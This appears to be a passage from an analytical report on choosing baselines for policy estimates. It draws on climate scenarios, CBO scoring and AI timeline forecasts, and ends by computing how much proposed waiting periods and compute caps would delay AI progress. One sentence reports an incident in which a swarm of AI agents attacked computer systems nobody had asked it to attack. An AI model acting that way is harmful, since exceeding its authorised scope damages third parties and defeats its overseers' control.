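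The IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, part of a 2025 report, also starts from a central case. In this Base Case, data centres use about 945 TWh in 2030, just under 3 percent of the world's electricity. Three other cases, Lift-Off, High Efficiency and Headwinds, vary how efficient AI becomes, how widely people use it and how severe the bottlenecks are. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* reports that by 2035 demand could be as much as 45 percent above the Base Case, or around 4.4 percent of the world's electricity.

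In 2026 the IEA raised its central figure for 2030 from 945 to only 950 TWh, although it expected the big technology companies to increase their investment by another 75 percent that year. According to *The IEA Weighs in*, by a peer reviewer of the 2025 report, the only significant revision was a lower Lift-Off case for the next few years. The IEA now considers very fast growth before 2030 less likely, but thinks demand could rise even higher after that if suppliers overcome the bottlenecks.

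To test an efficiency standard against these cases, a ministry has to estimate demand with and without the standard in each one. The difference will probably be small in the High Efficiency case, because the industry has already made many of the improvements that the standard would require. The ministry also has to consider that governments partly cause some of the bottlenecks. Slow permits and long queues for grid connections hold back growth in the Base Case, so a government that plans to speed up its permits cannot treat permit delays as fixed.

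### A rival pathway

Sometimes the decision-maker has already narrowed the options to two. The analyst can then subtract one option's result from the other's. In the example, fast deployment beats careful deployment by 3 points. Similarly, a company deciding whether to release a model can compare it with models already available.

An analyst comparing two pathways does not need to know what would happen if the government did nothing, and errors that affect both pathways equally cancel out. If the forecast for world trade is too gloomy and output will be 5 points higher on both pathways, the results rise from 120 and 117 to 125 and 122, and the difference is still 3. But if AI turns out to be less reliable than expected, output will probably fall more under fast deployment, which would change the difference.

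Using a rival pathway as the baseline shows which option is better but not whether either is worth having. Careful deployment yields only 1 point more than the trend, so if it costs the government more than that point is worth, the government would do better to leave things alone. An advocate of fast deployment can also easily rig the comparison by choosing a badly designed version of careful deployment as the rival, which makes fast deployment look better without improving it.

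### When people already expect the policy

The most likely future is hardest to use as a baseline when it already includes some of the policy under study. Suppose the licensing law in the invented example would reduce output in 2030 from 116 to 110 (which matches the frozen-use figure only by coincidence) and has a 50 percent chance of passing. The baseline of 113 is the average of the two outputs.

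The law would reduce the country's output by 6 points, but if the legislature measures the cost against the baseline of 113, it will find a loss of only 3. The baseline already includes the other 3 points because it accounts for the chance that the law will pass. As the law becomes more likely, its apparent cost shrinks. At a probability of 90 percent, the baseline is 110.6 and the law seems to cost 0.6 points, and once everybody is certain that it will pass, it seems to cost nothing.

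An analyst can also count part of the effect twice. Knowing that the law lowers output by 6 points, the analyst might subtract 6 from the baseline of 113 and predict an output of 107. But the baseline already includes half of that reduction, so the prediction is 3 points too low.

CBO has a standard procedure for actions that government agencies may take on their own. CBO (2007) explains that it includes an action in the baseline if it is clearly going to happen and leaves it out if it is unlikely. When the situation is quite uncertain, CBO typically includes half of the effect. In March 2025, for example, the health department proposed stricter rules for the insurance marketplaces, which CBO expected to leave 1.8 million more people uninsured in 2034. CBO included half of that increase, 900,000 people, in the baseline. When the House of Representatives passed a bill that would write most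 of the same rules into law, CBO attributed the other 900,000 to the bill. The two halves add up to the full effect, but someone who looks only at the estimate for the bill will see half of what the rules would do.

The estimate for a bill can therefore change while the bill stays the same. Once an agency issues a final rule, CBO counts all of it in the baseline, so a bill that repeats the rule has no further effect. The health department finalised its marketplace rule in June 2025, but several provisions were due to expire after one year. KFF's *CMS Marketplace Rule’s Sunset Provisions Could Help Congress Find Budget Reconciliation Savings* (2025) points out that these expiry dates could shift some of the savings from the rule to the bill.

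A change in the baseline made one student loan bill look better. In May 2024, CBO estimated that the College Cost Reduction Act would save $155 billion through changes to student grants and loans, and about $30 billion more by limiting what the executive could do. The Biden administration was then proposing to cancel more student debt, which added $85 to $95 billion to the costs in the baseline. Because the bill would also stop these new plans, it could now save $250 to $280 billion, according to CRFB's *College Cost Reduction Act Could Now Save $250-$280 Billion*. A government could exploit this by announcing an AI licensing scheme before asking for an estimate of its cost, which could move half the cost into the baseline.

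Circular A-4 offers a better solution for a related case, in which an agency writes a rule that only restates what a law already requires. The rule has no effect if the baseline includes the law, so the 2003 edition tells the agency to use the world before the law as its baseline. The same approach works for a policy that is expected but not yet in force. The analyst removes it from the baseline, leaves in the other expected policies, and reports its probability separately. In the example, the legislature would learn that the licensing law causes a 6-point loss and has a 50 percent chance of passing.

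Removing a policy from the baseline takes some care. The legislature might pass the licensing law only after a serious AI accident. Most futures with the law would then also include an accident, and an analyst who simply compared them with futures without the law would attribute the accident's damage to the law. The analyst should compare outcomes with and without the law separately in a world with an accident and in a world without one, as with the fast and slow worlds in the earlier examples. People also react to laws before they pass. If two laboratories begin to wait 30 days before using their new models because they expect a law to require it, the law has caused that wait. An analyst who treats the wait as the laboratories' normal practice will conclude that the law has no effect.

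### Matching the baseline to the question

This suggests that the analyst should identify the decision, work out what would happen if it went the other way, and use that as the baseline. The pathway and the baseline should then differ only in the decision and its consequences. For a cabinet choosing between fast and careful deployment, the relevant figure is the 3-point difference between them. If the cabinet would otherwise do nothing, the baseline is the result of doing nothing, which would be 116 if the licensing law is unlikely to pass and lower if it is likely. A world without AI is the right baseline only for people who want to know AI's total contribution, such as economists explaining past growth.

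Critics can object that under this rule, people will just argue about which question to ask instead of which baseline to use. A minister who wants a large number can ask what AI does for the country, an opponent who wants a small one can ask whether a more careful policy would do almost as well, and each will have the correct baseline for their question. CBO's approach leaves far less room for this. Its baseline may be unrealistic, but sponsors can't choose a more flattering one, and legislators can compare hundreds of bills against the same baseline.

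For a legislature that judges hundreds of bills, the objection is decisive, and a common baseline is worth using despite its flaws. AI deployment has no equivalent of CBO. The companies and governments that make the decisions often publish the comparisons too, so they can choose both the question and the baseline. They should still match the baseline to the decision, because otherwise the result does not help anyone make it. But they should also report the effect against one common baseline, chosen before they know the results. In the example, the minister would report 3 points over careful deployment and 4 points over current trends, and would have to explain any claim of 12 points.

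## Justifying a baseline and checking it against events

Two analysts who both extend "current trends" can arrive at very different baselines, so the label alone is no reason to trust either one. Readers need to see the data behind the starting point, the mechanism expected to continue the trend, and how well the method performs on past data. They also need to know how much the result changes under different main assumptions, who outside the team has checked it, and when the analyst will revise it.

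### What a justification contains

One recent AI forecast is simple enough to check by hand. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimate when AI will take over programming at the leading AI companies. Their milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model starts from the present uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's programmers. It assumes that the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate until it reaches the level needed for the milestone:

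months to the milestone = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. The doubling time applies to the part of the uplift above 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19. This takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028.

The starting point is the least reliable of the three numbers. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran an experiment on programmers working with and without AI, and the results imply an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. But METR (2026) considers the result unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably biases the estimate downwards. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not reliably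 measure working time for people who run several AI agents at once. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at about 4 on average. Such surveys can overestimate uplift. In an earlier METR experiment, described by Sarma and colleagues, experienced programmers were 19 percent slower with AI but believed that it had made them 20 percent faster.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter:

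| Assumption changed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift needed is 32 | September 2028 |

Disagreement about the present uplift from AI moves the date by 20 months, while raising the requirement from 20 to 32 moves it by only four months. An analyst with time to improve just one of these numbers should work on the present uplift, even though it seems the easiest to know.

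Steady doubling describes a trend without explaining it. The usual explanation is that better AI helps researchers build the next AI sooner. Once the analyst states this mechanism, readers can work out what would break the trend, such as computing power growing too slowly for researchers to test their ideas.

An analyst can make almost any flexible curve fit the data used to draw it, so a test on past data should use data held back from the fitting. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves, some straight and some bending upwards, to each of four measures of AI capability and compares how well they predict held-back data. It finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures. An analyst whose baseline extends the older, slower trend now needs to argue why the acceleration should end.

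AI baselines are weakest on outside review. Sarma and colleagues write that influential forecasting models usually come from a single team or person, and that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results or check the code for errors. One error appeared in a graph that accompanied the AI 2027 scenario, which showed the length of the coding tasks AI can complete growing faster than the scenario's own model implied.

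The AI Futures Project plans to update its forecasts every quarter, but new evidence made its August forecasts obsolete in less than three months. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend also tying reassessment to observable events, such as AI taking over more than half of AI research.

### How a worst case became "business as usual"

Climate researchers have had a long public dispute over a baseline called RCP8.5, a pathway of future emissions that they chose in 2007 as a high case for their climate models. In it, human activity adds 8.5 watts of heating per square metre by 2100, which put it in the top tenth of the scenarios then available. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* points out that this ranking did not mean such heating had a 10 percent chance, because nobody had designed the scenarios to be equally likely.

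In RCP8.5, annual carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. This was less far-fetched when the pathway was published in 2011 than it is today, because global emissions had risen by 30 percent in a decade and clean energy was expensive. Even then, RCP8.5 was meant as a worst case. Other scenarios without climate policy had far lower emissions and were just as plausible, according to Hausfather, Peters and Forster in *On the death of RCP8.5*.

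They blame what followed partly on poor communication between the energy modellers who develop such pathways and the climate scientists who use them. RCP8.5 contained no climate policy, which can easily be taken to mean that it shows what happens if we carry on as we are. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, noted that a sizeable share of new studies on climate impacts used the pathway by then, and that people frequently called it "business as usual". *Projecting potential distribution of Eucryptorrhynchus scrobiculatus Motschulsky and E. brandti (Harold)*, a 2017 paper on where two species of weevil could live in a warmer climate, shows the confusion. It introduces RCP8.5 as the most pessimistic scenario, and in the next sentence calls it business as usual, "and perhaps the most likely".

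In 2017, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for a pathway in which people turn coal into vehicle fuel once oil runs short. In January 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that researchers should stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They wrote that RCP8.5 was becoming less plausible every year as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, did not object to dropping the term "business as usual" but did not think the change would be very substantive. He is right about the physics of the climate, since a model responds to emissions in the same way whatever people call them. But the label matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what a policy has achieved, because they estimate its effect by subtracting the outcome from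 the scenario labelled "business as usual".

Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy made the best-known defence of RCP8.5 in August 2020, which Woodwell Climate summarises in *“Worst case” CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*. Total emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1 percent of RCP8.5, and the pathway was also the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. Using a lower pathway for the previous 15 years would assume emissions cuts that had not happened. The three also thought that decision-makers need scenarios for the next few decades more than for 2100.

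The 1 percent match is weaker evidence than it seems because a cumulative total hides changes of direction. If emissions run 5 percent above a pathway for seven years and 5 percent below it for the next seven, the total fits almost perfectly even though emissions have already diverged from the pathway. RCP8.5's most doubtful assumptions also concern the later part of the century, so agreement with emissions from 2005 to 2020 cannot test them. The point about time horizons is stronger. A city planning its drains for 2045 can use a pathway that goes wrong in 2080, as long as nobody reuses it to estimate what climate policy achieves by 2100.

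In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe the newest generation of scenarios, which climate modellers will use for the next IPCC assessment. They call emissions at the level of SSP5-8.5, the successor to the old high case, RCP8.5, "implausible", citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. Recent emissions have largely followed a middle pathway, according to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*.

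The committee's new "High" scenario has emissions as high as it considers plausible if governments roll back their climate policies. The final figures, as Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, gives them, are far below the old ones:

| Scenario | CO₂ emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes a year) | Total, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (old high case) | 126 | 7,600 | 4.7 °C |
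| High | 55 | 3,820 | 3.3 °C |
| Medium | 34 | 2,814 | 2.9 °C |

The committee also dropped the baselines without any climate policy and replaced them as a benchmark with Medium, which freezes policies as they stood in 2025. To prevent the mistake people made with RCP8.5, Van Vuuren and colleagues state that nobody should treat Medium as the most likely future.

The new scenario set had the outside review that AI baselines lack. The committee sent a draft to an advisory group of around 80 people in late 2023, opened a second draft to scientists and other users in 2024, and then went through the journal's public review. Detlef van Vuuren told E&E News that retiring the old high case wasn't a foregone conclusion, but the committee eventually found it too extreme to be useful to policymakers. Even after this review, van Vuuren and colleagues call plausibility "a subjective judgment" and accept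 that the future may fall outside their range.

Review also takes time. The emissions data for the previous generation of climate scenarios ended in 2015 and the last climate model runs came in 2020, so the first five projected years had already passed by then. The new scenarios match observations up to 2023 and stay close to recent trends until 2025. A delay of a few years is tolerable for a pathway that runs to 2100, but it would use up the whole period of an AI baseline that runs to 2030.

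### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025. In this scenario, AI companies automate programming at the start of 2027 and reach superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by the end of the year. The authors included many numbers so that people could check them later, and in February 2026 they did so themselves. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) find that the quantitative measures had moved at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. A preliminary analysis with more data raised the figure to about 75 percent in July, and by August the group's estimate was 70 to 90 percent.

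The 65 percent is an average of very unequal results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion months late. The grade for the length of coding tasks depends on which forecast is used for comparison. Progress was at 104 percent of the pace in a central run of the authors' model, but at 66 percent of the pace in the graph with the error. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raises the overall figure to 75 percent, though Lifland and Kokotajlo consider that the worse indicator.

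Dividing the scenario's timings by the pace gives revised dates. The scenario's takeoff, from automated programming to superintelligence, began 21 months after publication and ended after 33. At 65 percent of the pace, these become 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 percent, it runs from August 2027 to December 2028. These dates assume a constant pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, and after adjusting for this they estimated that the takeoff would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

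In November, the same group announced that events were ahead of the scenario. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). In AI 2027, the speed-up does not reach that level until five months later.

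Both findings can be true. The 65 and 75 percent figures describe how far many measures, including benchmark scores, revenue and computing power, had moved since April 2025. The five-month figure covers only the speed-up from AI at one company in the autumn of 2026. That speed-up can be ahead of the scenario even though the other measures are behind it. If the speed-up lasts, the other measures should start to catch up.

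Still, in February Lifland and Kokotajlo had listed the speed-up of AI research among the measures that were behind, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. Within nine months it was ahead. Part of the change is probably real, and part may come from the switch from their own estimates to METR's rough one. METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration between 1.3 and 3. With the same 80 percent share, the speed-up due to AI could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4, and a figure near the bottom of that range would probably eliminate the lead.

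The group's own forecasts have moved a good deal as well. These are the median dates its two most cited members gave for the automated coder during 2026:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In 2025 Kokotajlo first moved his date further away, and then over about seven months he moved it almost two years closer. In November the group switched to a more demanding milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", which is an AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world if it could have only one of them. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. Now all the forecasters think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress.

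The forecasters' separate methods mostly give dates between February 2027 and mid-2028, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of them rely on data about Anthropic, some of it reported by the company's own staff. An error in that data would shift all of those dates together. The medians also don't show how unsure the forecasters were. In August, Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that the automated coder would arrive after October 2070.

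Most other forecasters did worse than AI 2027 and erred in the opposite direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself, who had been more bullish than most, predicted a score of 32 percent on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI reached 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the prize problems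 in September 2026.

The forecasters missed badly on test scores, mathematics and revenue, but most of them correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, so it doesn't follow that every AI baseline should be faster. The misses also share a cause, a wrong guess about the trend, so dozens of them count as little more than one mistake. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd often settled on a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one.

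### Why AI baselines keep moving

Forecasts change because of new evidence, but often also because of changes in measurement and judgement. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) give several reasons for the shift in April. The new evidence was that recent models had continued the fast growth in the length of coding tasks AI can complete. The measurement had also changed. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its test collection from 170 tasks to 228 and revised 53 of them, and the new version showed a faster trend. Finally, Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need from three years to one. Someone who sees only the new date cannot tell how much each of these contributed to the shift.

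Policy also changes baselines. The group's August forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, and the November ones assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If the industry pauses next year, the milestones will come later than forecast, but the forecasts will still be right about the case they describe. A baseline meant to show the most likely future, however, needs revising whenever a pause becomes more or less likely. Such revisions can go either way, as the climate scenarios show. Climate policy helped make the old high case implausible, but the Trump administration now supports rolling that policy back, and the new High scenario assumes such a rollback.

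The third cause is reflexivity, where a published forecast changes what people do and so changes the outcome. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law. Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals, and the semiconductor industry then used the trend as the baseline for its technology roadmaps. Moore later described it as "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew that it would fall behind if it did not keep pace. Forecasts of rapid AI progress could work the same way by attracting money and talent.

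A forecast could also help prevent what it describes. Lifland and colleagues use their November forecast to call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments and companies took this advice, the superhuman researcher would not arrive in 2027.

Nobody can say how large either effect is, because we can't observe what would have happened without AI 2027. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and people at AI companies belong to the same social circles, so their errors may be correlated. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they give a little weight to the fact that researchers at AI companies expect to automate their own work soon. But if those researchers formed their views partly by reading AI 2027, the forecasters are to some extent counting their own opinion as evidence. Forecasters can at least reduce this problem by asking researchers what they have observed,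 as well as when they expect a milestone.

### Wrong, or overtaken by events

When the old high case disappeared from the climate scenarios, President Trump posted that the United Nations' climate committee had admitted that its projections were wrong, while some climate writers presented the change as evidence of progress. Hausfather and colleagues see some truth in both views and try to estimate how much. Warming in 2100 is about 1.7 degrees lower in the new Medium scenario than in RCP8.5. But the published scenarios without new climate policy averaged only about 3.5 degrees, 0.7 above Medium. By this estimate, policy and cheaper technology have lowered expected warming by 0.7 degrees. The other degree was not a reduction, because the world was probably never heading for RCP8.5.

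They admit that nobody can know the true baseline, and some critics find even this account too generous. *How different are RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 climate change impacts?* argues that researchers gave up RCP8.5 too late and that it is revisionist history to credit mainly climate policy with making it implausible. Hausfather and colleagues reply to such views that cheap technology is partly a result of policy. German and Japanese subsidies helped lower the price of solar panels, and Chinese investment lowered it much further.

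A baseline was wrong if it was already a poor reading of the evidence when people adopted it, or if its conditions held and the outcome still fell well outside its stated range. Events have overtaken a baseline if it was reasonable at the time and one of its conditions later failed. RCP8.5 was a reasonable worst case in 2011 that events have since overtaken, but it was wrong from the start as "business as usual". Events overtook the 1935 forecast of the American population when birth rates rose, although readers who ignored the forecast's condition were wrong.

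The AI Futures Project's August model looks wrong rather than overtaken by events. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, it gave less than a 4 percent chance that progress would be 1.7 times as fast by November. A slowdown cannot explain the miss, because it would have pushed the result the other way. Either METR's estimate is too high, something unlikely happened, or the model has a fault. Lifland and colleagues lean towards a fault and list several possibilities, but have not been able to settle on one.

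If events have made a baseline out of date, the analyst can update the data and keep the method, but if the baseline was wrong to begin with, the analyst also has to revisit every comparison that relied on it. Analysts therefore have a motive to blame every miss on unlucky events. The best protection is to make them write down in advance the conditions under which the baseline would count as wrong.

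The difference also affects how much credit a policy gets. Suppose that governments slow AI down in early 2027, and that AI companies automate programming a year later than in the AI 2027 scenario. The slowdown could have caused at most five months of that delay. Up to the middle of 2026, progress ran at about 75 percent of the scenario's pace without any such policy, and at that pace the milestone would have come seven months late anyway. A minister who credited the slowdown with the whole year would be counting the scenario's error as an effect of the policy.

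## Computing the difference: how much a slowdown delays AI

To calculate how much a slowdown delays AI, an analyst needs the dates a milestone is reached with and without the slowdown. Since only one of these dates can ever be observed, the analyst can use a simulation to produce both.

### Matched runs

At each step of a simulation, the computer calculates the next state of the world from the current state and everybody's actions. *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes an economy this way, with households, firms, banks and governments that each act on the little they can observe. A simulation of AI progress has laboratories, chips and research results instead.

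In a matched pair, both runs start from the same state and use the same parameters, such as how much a better model speeds up research. They also use the same random draws, so if lightning knocks out a data centre in the seventh month of one run, it does so in the other. Only one run includes the policy. The analyst repeats this with other parameters and draws, often thousands of times, to see how much the policy's effect varies.

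The two runs share draws only for events that the policy can't influence, such as lightning. Other events can differ between the runs. If a rival laboratory would rush out a model because of the policy, it should do so only in the run with the policy.

An analyst can be less sure that both runs should have the same parameters. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so a pattern measured under the old policy may not hold under the new one. Mi and colleagues recount that his argument led economists to model people's decisions instead of relying on past patterns. In a simulation of an AI slowdown, the parameters may describe how researchers work when they can use any model they like. If a rule takes away their best model, they will look for substitutes, and an analyst who ignores this will probably overstate the delay.

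### Percentages, levels and delays

The percentage deviation compares the two runs at the same moment:

D(h) = 100 × (X_pathway(h) / X_baseline(h) − 1)

Mi and colleagues had a language model set taxes in a simulated economy, either directly or after trying out several policies in the simulation. Trying out policies first raised GDP in 2025 by 10.29 percent in a world with an epidemic and by 8.89 percent in a world without one. Each figure compares the two methods within the same world, so neither includes the damage from the epidemic.

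The analyst can also subtract one level from the other, or measure the delay, meaning how many months later the pathway reaches a level that the baseline has already reached. Suppose that an index of AI capability stands at 100 today and doubles every five months, and that a policy puts it two months behind:

| Month | Baseline | With the policy | Level difference | Percentage deviation | Delay |
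|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 303 | −97 | −24% | 2 months |
| 20 | 1,600 | 1,213 | −387 | −24% | 2 months |

The level difference quadruples between month 10 and month 20, although the policy adds no further delay. The percentage difference stays the same here, but it depends on how fast the index grows. If the index doubled only once a year, the same two-month delay would leave it 11 percent below the baseline.

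Delay is usually the best measure of a slowdown. Safety researchers and legislators can compare it with the time they need for their own work, and nobody has to agree on the units of a capability index. Delay works badly when the pathway never reaches a given level, or when the baseline is nearly flat. In an economy growing by 1 percent a year, losing half a percent of output looks like a six-month delay, which sounds worse than it is. Level differences suit things that people count or pay for, such as the number of unemployment benefit claimants, and quantities that are already percentages. If unemployment rises from 4 to 5 percent, most readers will understand "one percentage point" better than "25 percent".

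### The median delay

Thousands of matched pairs give thousands of delays, and analysts usually report the median. They have to take it at the right stage of the calculation. Here are three invented pairs of runs, with dates in months from today:

| Run | Baseline | With the policy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| Medium progress | 24 | 26 | 2 |
| Slow progress | 60 | 90 | 30 |
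| Median | 24 | 26 | 6 |

The median delay is 6 months, but the gap between the two medians is only 2. The gap depends entirely on the run with medium progress, which happens to be the one where the policy does least. Someone who wants to know how long the policy typically delays the milestone needs the 6. The 2 shows only how far the middle of the forecast moves. (Averages don't have this problem. The average date moves from 32 to 44.7 months, and the average delay is also 12.7.)

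Readers can't work out a median delay from two published median dates, or add a median delay to a baseline date to get the median date under the policy.

The example also shows why each policy run needs to be matched with its own baseline. Without this matching, there would be nine possible pairings, with apparent delays ranging from −42 to 78 months. In three of them, the policy would seem to speed AI up.

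### Amodei's speed limit

Dario Amodei's proposals to slow AI down are a real case where this calculation applies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for acting in September. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. Amodei thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He believes that with today's models, "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use the time to make AI safer.

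Amodei proposes legislation that would impose a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a new model with significantly greater capabilities to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The aim is to prevent a chain in which each AI builds the next without human involvement or understanding. Amodei does not want a general pause, which in November he called "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

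Anthropic's own 14-day experiment is much shorter. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) connects the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. The company has also delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by then.

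### The estimated delays

Most of the published estimates come from the AI Futures Project, whose model projects AI progress with a policy and on the no-slowdown baseline.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), written for the group, discusses a different policy, a cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable.

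| Policy | Milestone | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
| Wait of 60–90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| Wait of 14 days | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| Wait of 14 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
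| Wait of 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Wait of 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Pretraining six weeks later | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| Research capped at 15 percent of compute | Intelligence explosion | about a year | Larsen and Dean |

Gould and Bostock conclude that the waiting period falls well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for, and on these figures they are right. But Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days only as a starting point, and the wait is one of five principles in his plan for legislation. A fairer comparison would be between the year or two and the combined effect of the whole plan, which nobody has estimated.

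The delays also look larger when compared with the time left in the baseline. The AI Futures Project's median date for AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work is July 2027, six months after the wait would begin in the simulation. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would lengthen that period by more than half. For someone who expects the same milestone in 2040, the delay would be a small change.

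### Why the milestones differ

As Gould and Bostock explain, research continues during a waiting period with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the delayed one. The laboratory loses the extra contribution the delayed model would have made.

In a hypothetical laboratory, each new model requires as much research as the staff could do in 12 months without AI. The laboratory has just finished model A, which doubles the speed of research. Its predecessor gave no speed-up. Model B will make research four times as fast as it is without AI, C eight times and D sixteen times. Without a wait, the laboratory needs 6 months to build B, 3 for C and 1.5 for D.

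Now add a two-month wait. For the first two months of work on B, the staff can't use A, so they get through only two months' worth of the research. They do the other ten months' worth at double speed, which takes five months. B therefore takes 7 months instead of 6. The same calculation gives 4 months for C and 2.5 for D. Each model costs the laboratory one extra month, half the length of the wait, because the old model is half as fast as the new one. As long as building a model takes longer than the wait, the rule is:

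delay per model = wait × (1 − speed with old model / speed with new model)

The delays add up, so Model B comes one month late, C two months and D three, by which point the total delay is longer than the wait. The real estimates follow the same pattern. AI that fully automates research comes early in the sequence, so it is delayed by about the length of the wait. Superintelligence is delayed longer because it comes after further rounds of improvement, each with its own wait.

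The next model, E, takes 0.75 months without a wait. With the two-month wait, the laboratory builds E using only C and finishes in 1.5 months, before it is allowed to use D, so a longer wait for D would not delay E any further. By this point, a half-month wait has delayed the laboratory by 1 month in total, and a two-month wait, which is four times as long, has delayed it by 3.75 months. The delay to superintelligence also grows more slowly than the wait. A 60-day wait is 4.3 times as long as a 14-day wait, but the delay it causes is only 3.4 times as long, at 126 days compared with 37.

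Häggström's criticism of the 14-day wait allows a rough check. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Anthropic's models lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. If all research stopped for 14 days each time, the waits would add 84 days. If only half of each wait were lost, as in the invented laboratory, they would add 42 days, close to the 37 from the far more detailed model.

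The pretraining delay has a small effect for a similar reason. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, and the training run can use whatever the researchers have learned by January. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the resulting delay, but a six-week pause would still set progress back by far less than six weeks.

### How a compute cap differs

Larsen and Dean's cap covers training better models, running experiments, producing training data and any use of AI inside the company for these purposes. In their illustrative example, a company reduces the share of its computing power used for such work from 66 percent to 20 percent, and most of the freed computing power goes to serving customers.

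A quick calculation suggests that a year is the right order of magnitude for the delay from a 15 percent cap. Going from 66 to 15 percent leaves the researchers with less than a quarter of their previous computing power. In *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a variant of the AI Futures Project's model, total computing power grows by about 180 percent a year, or 2.8-fold. At that rate, the capped researchers need about 17 months to get back to where they started. If computing power were all that mattered, they would stay 17 months behind. But they still have their ideas and staff, which should shorten the delay, while the loss of AI help along the way should lengthen it.

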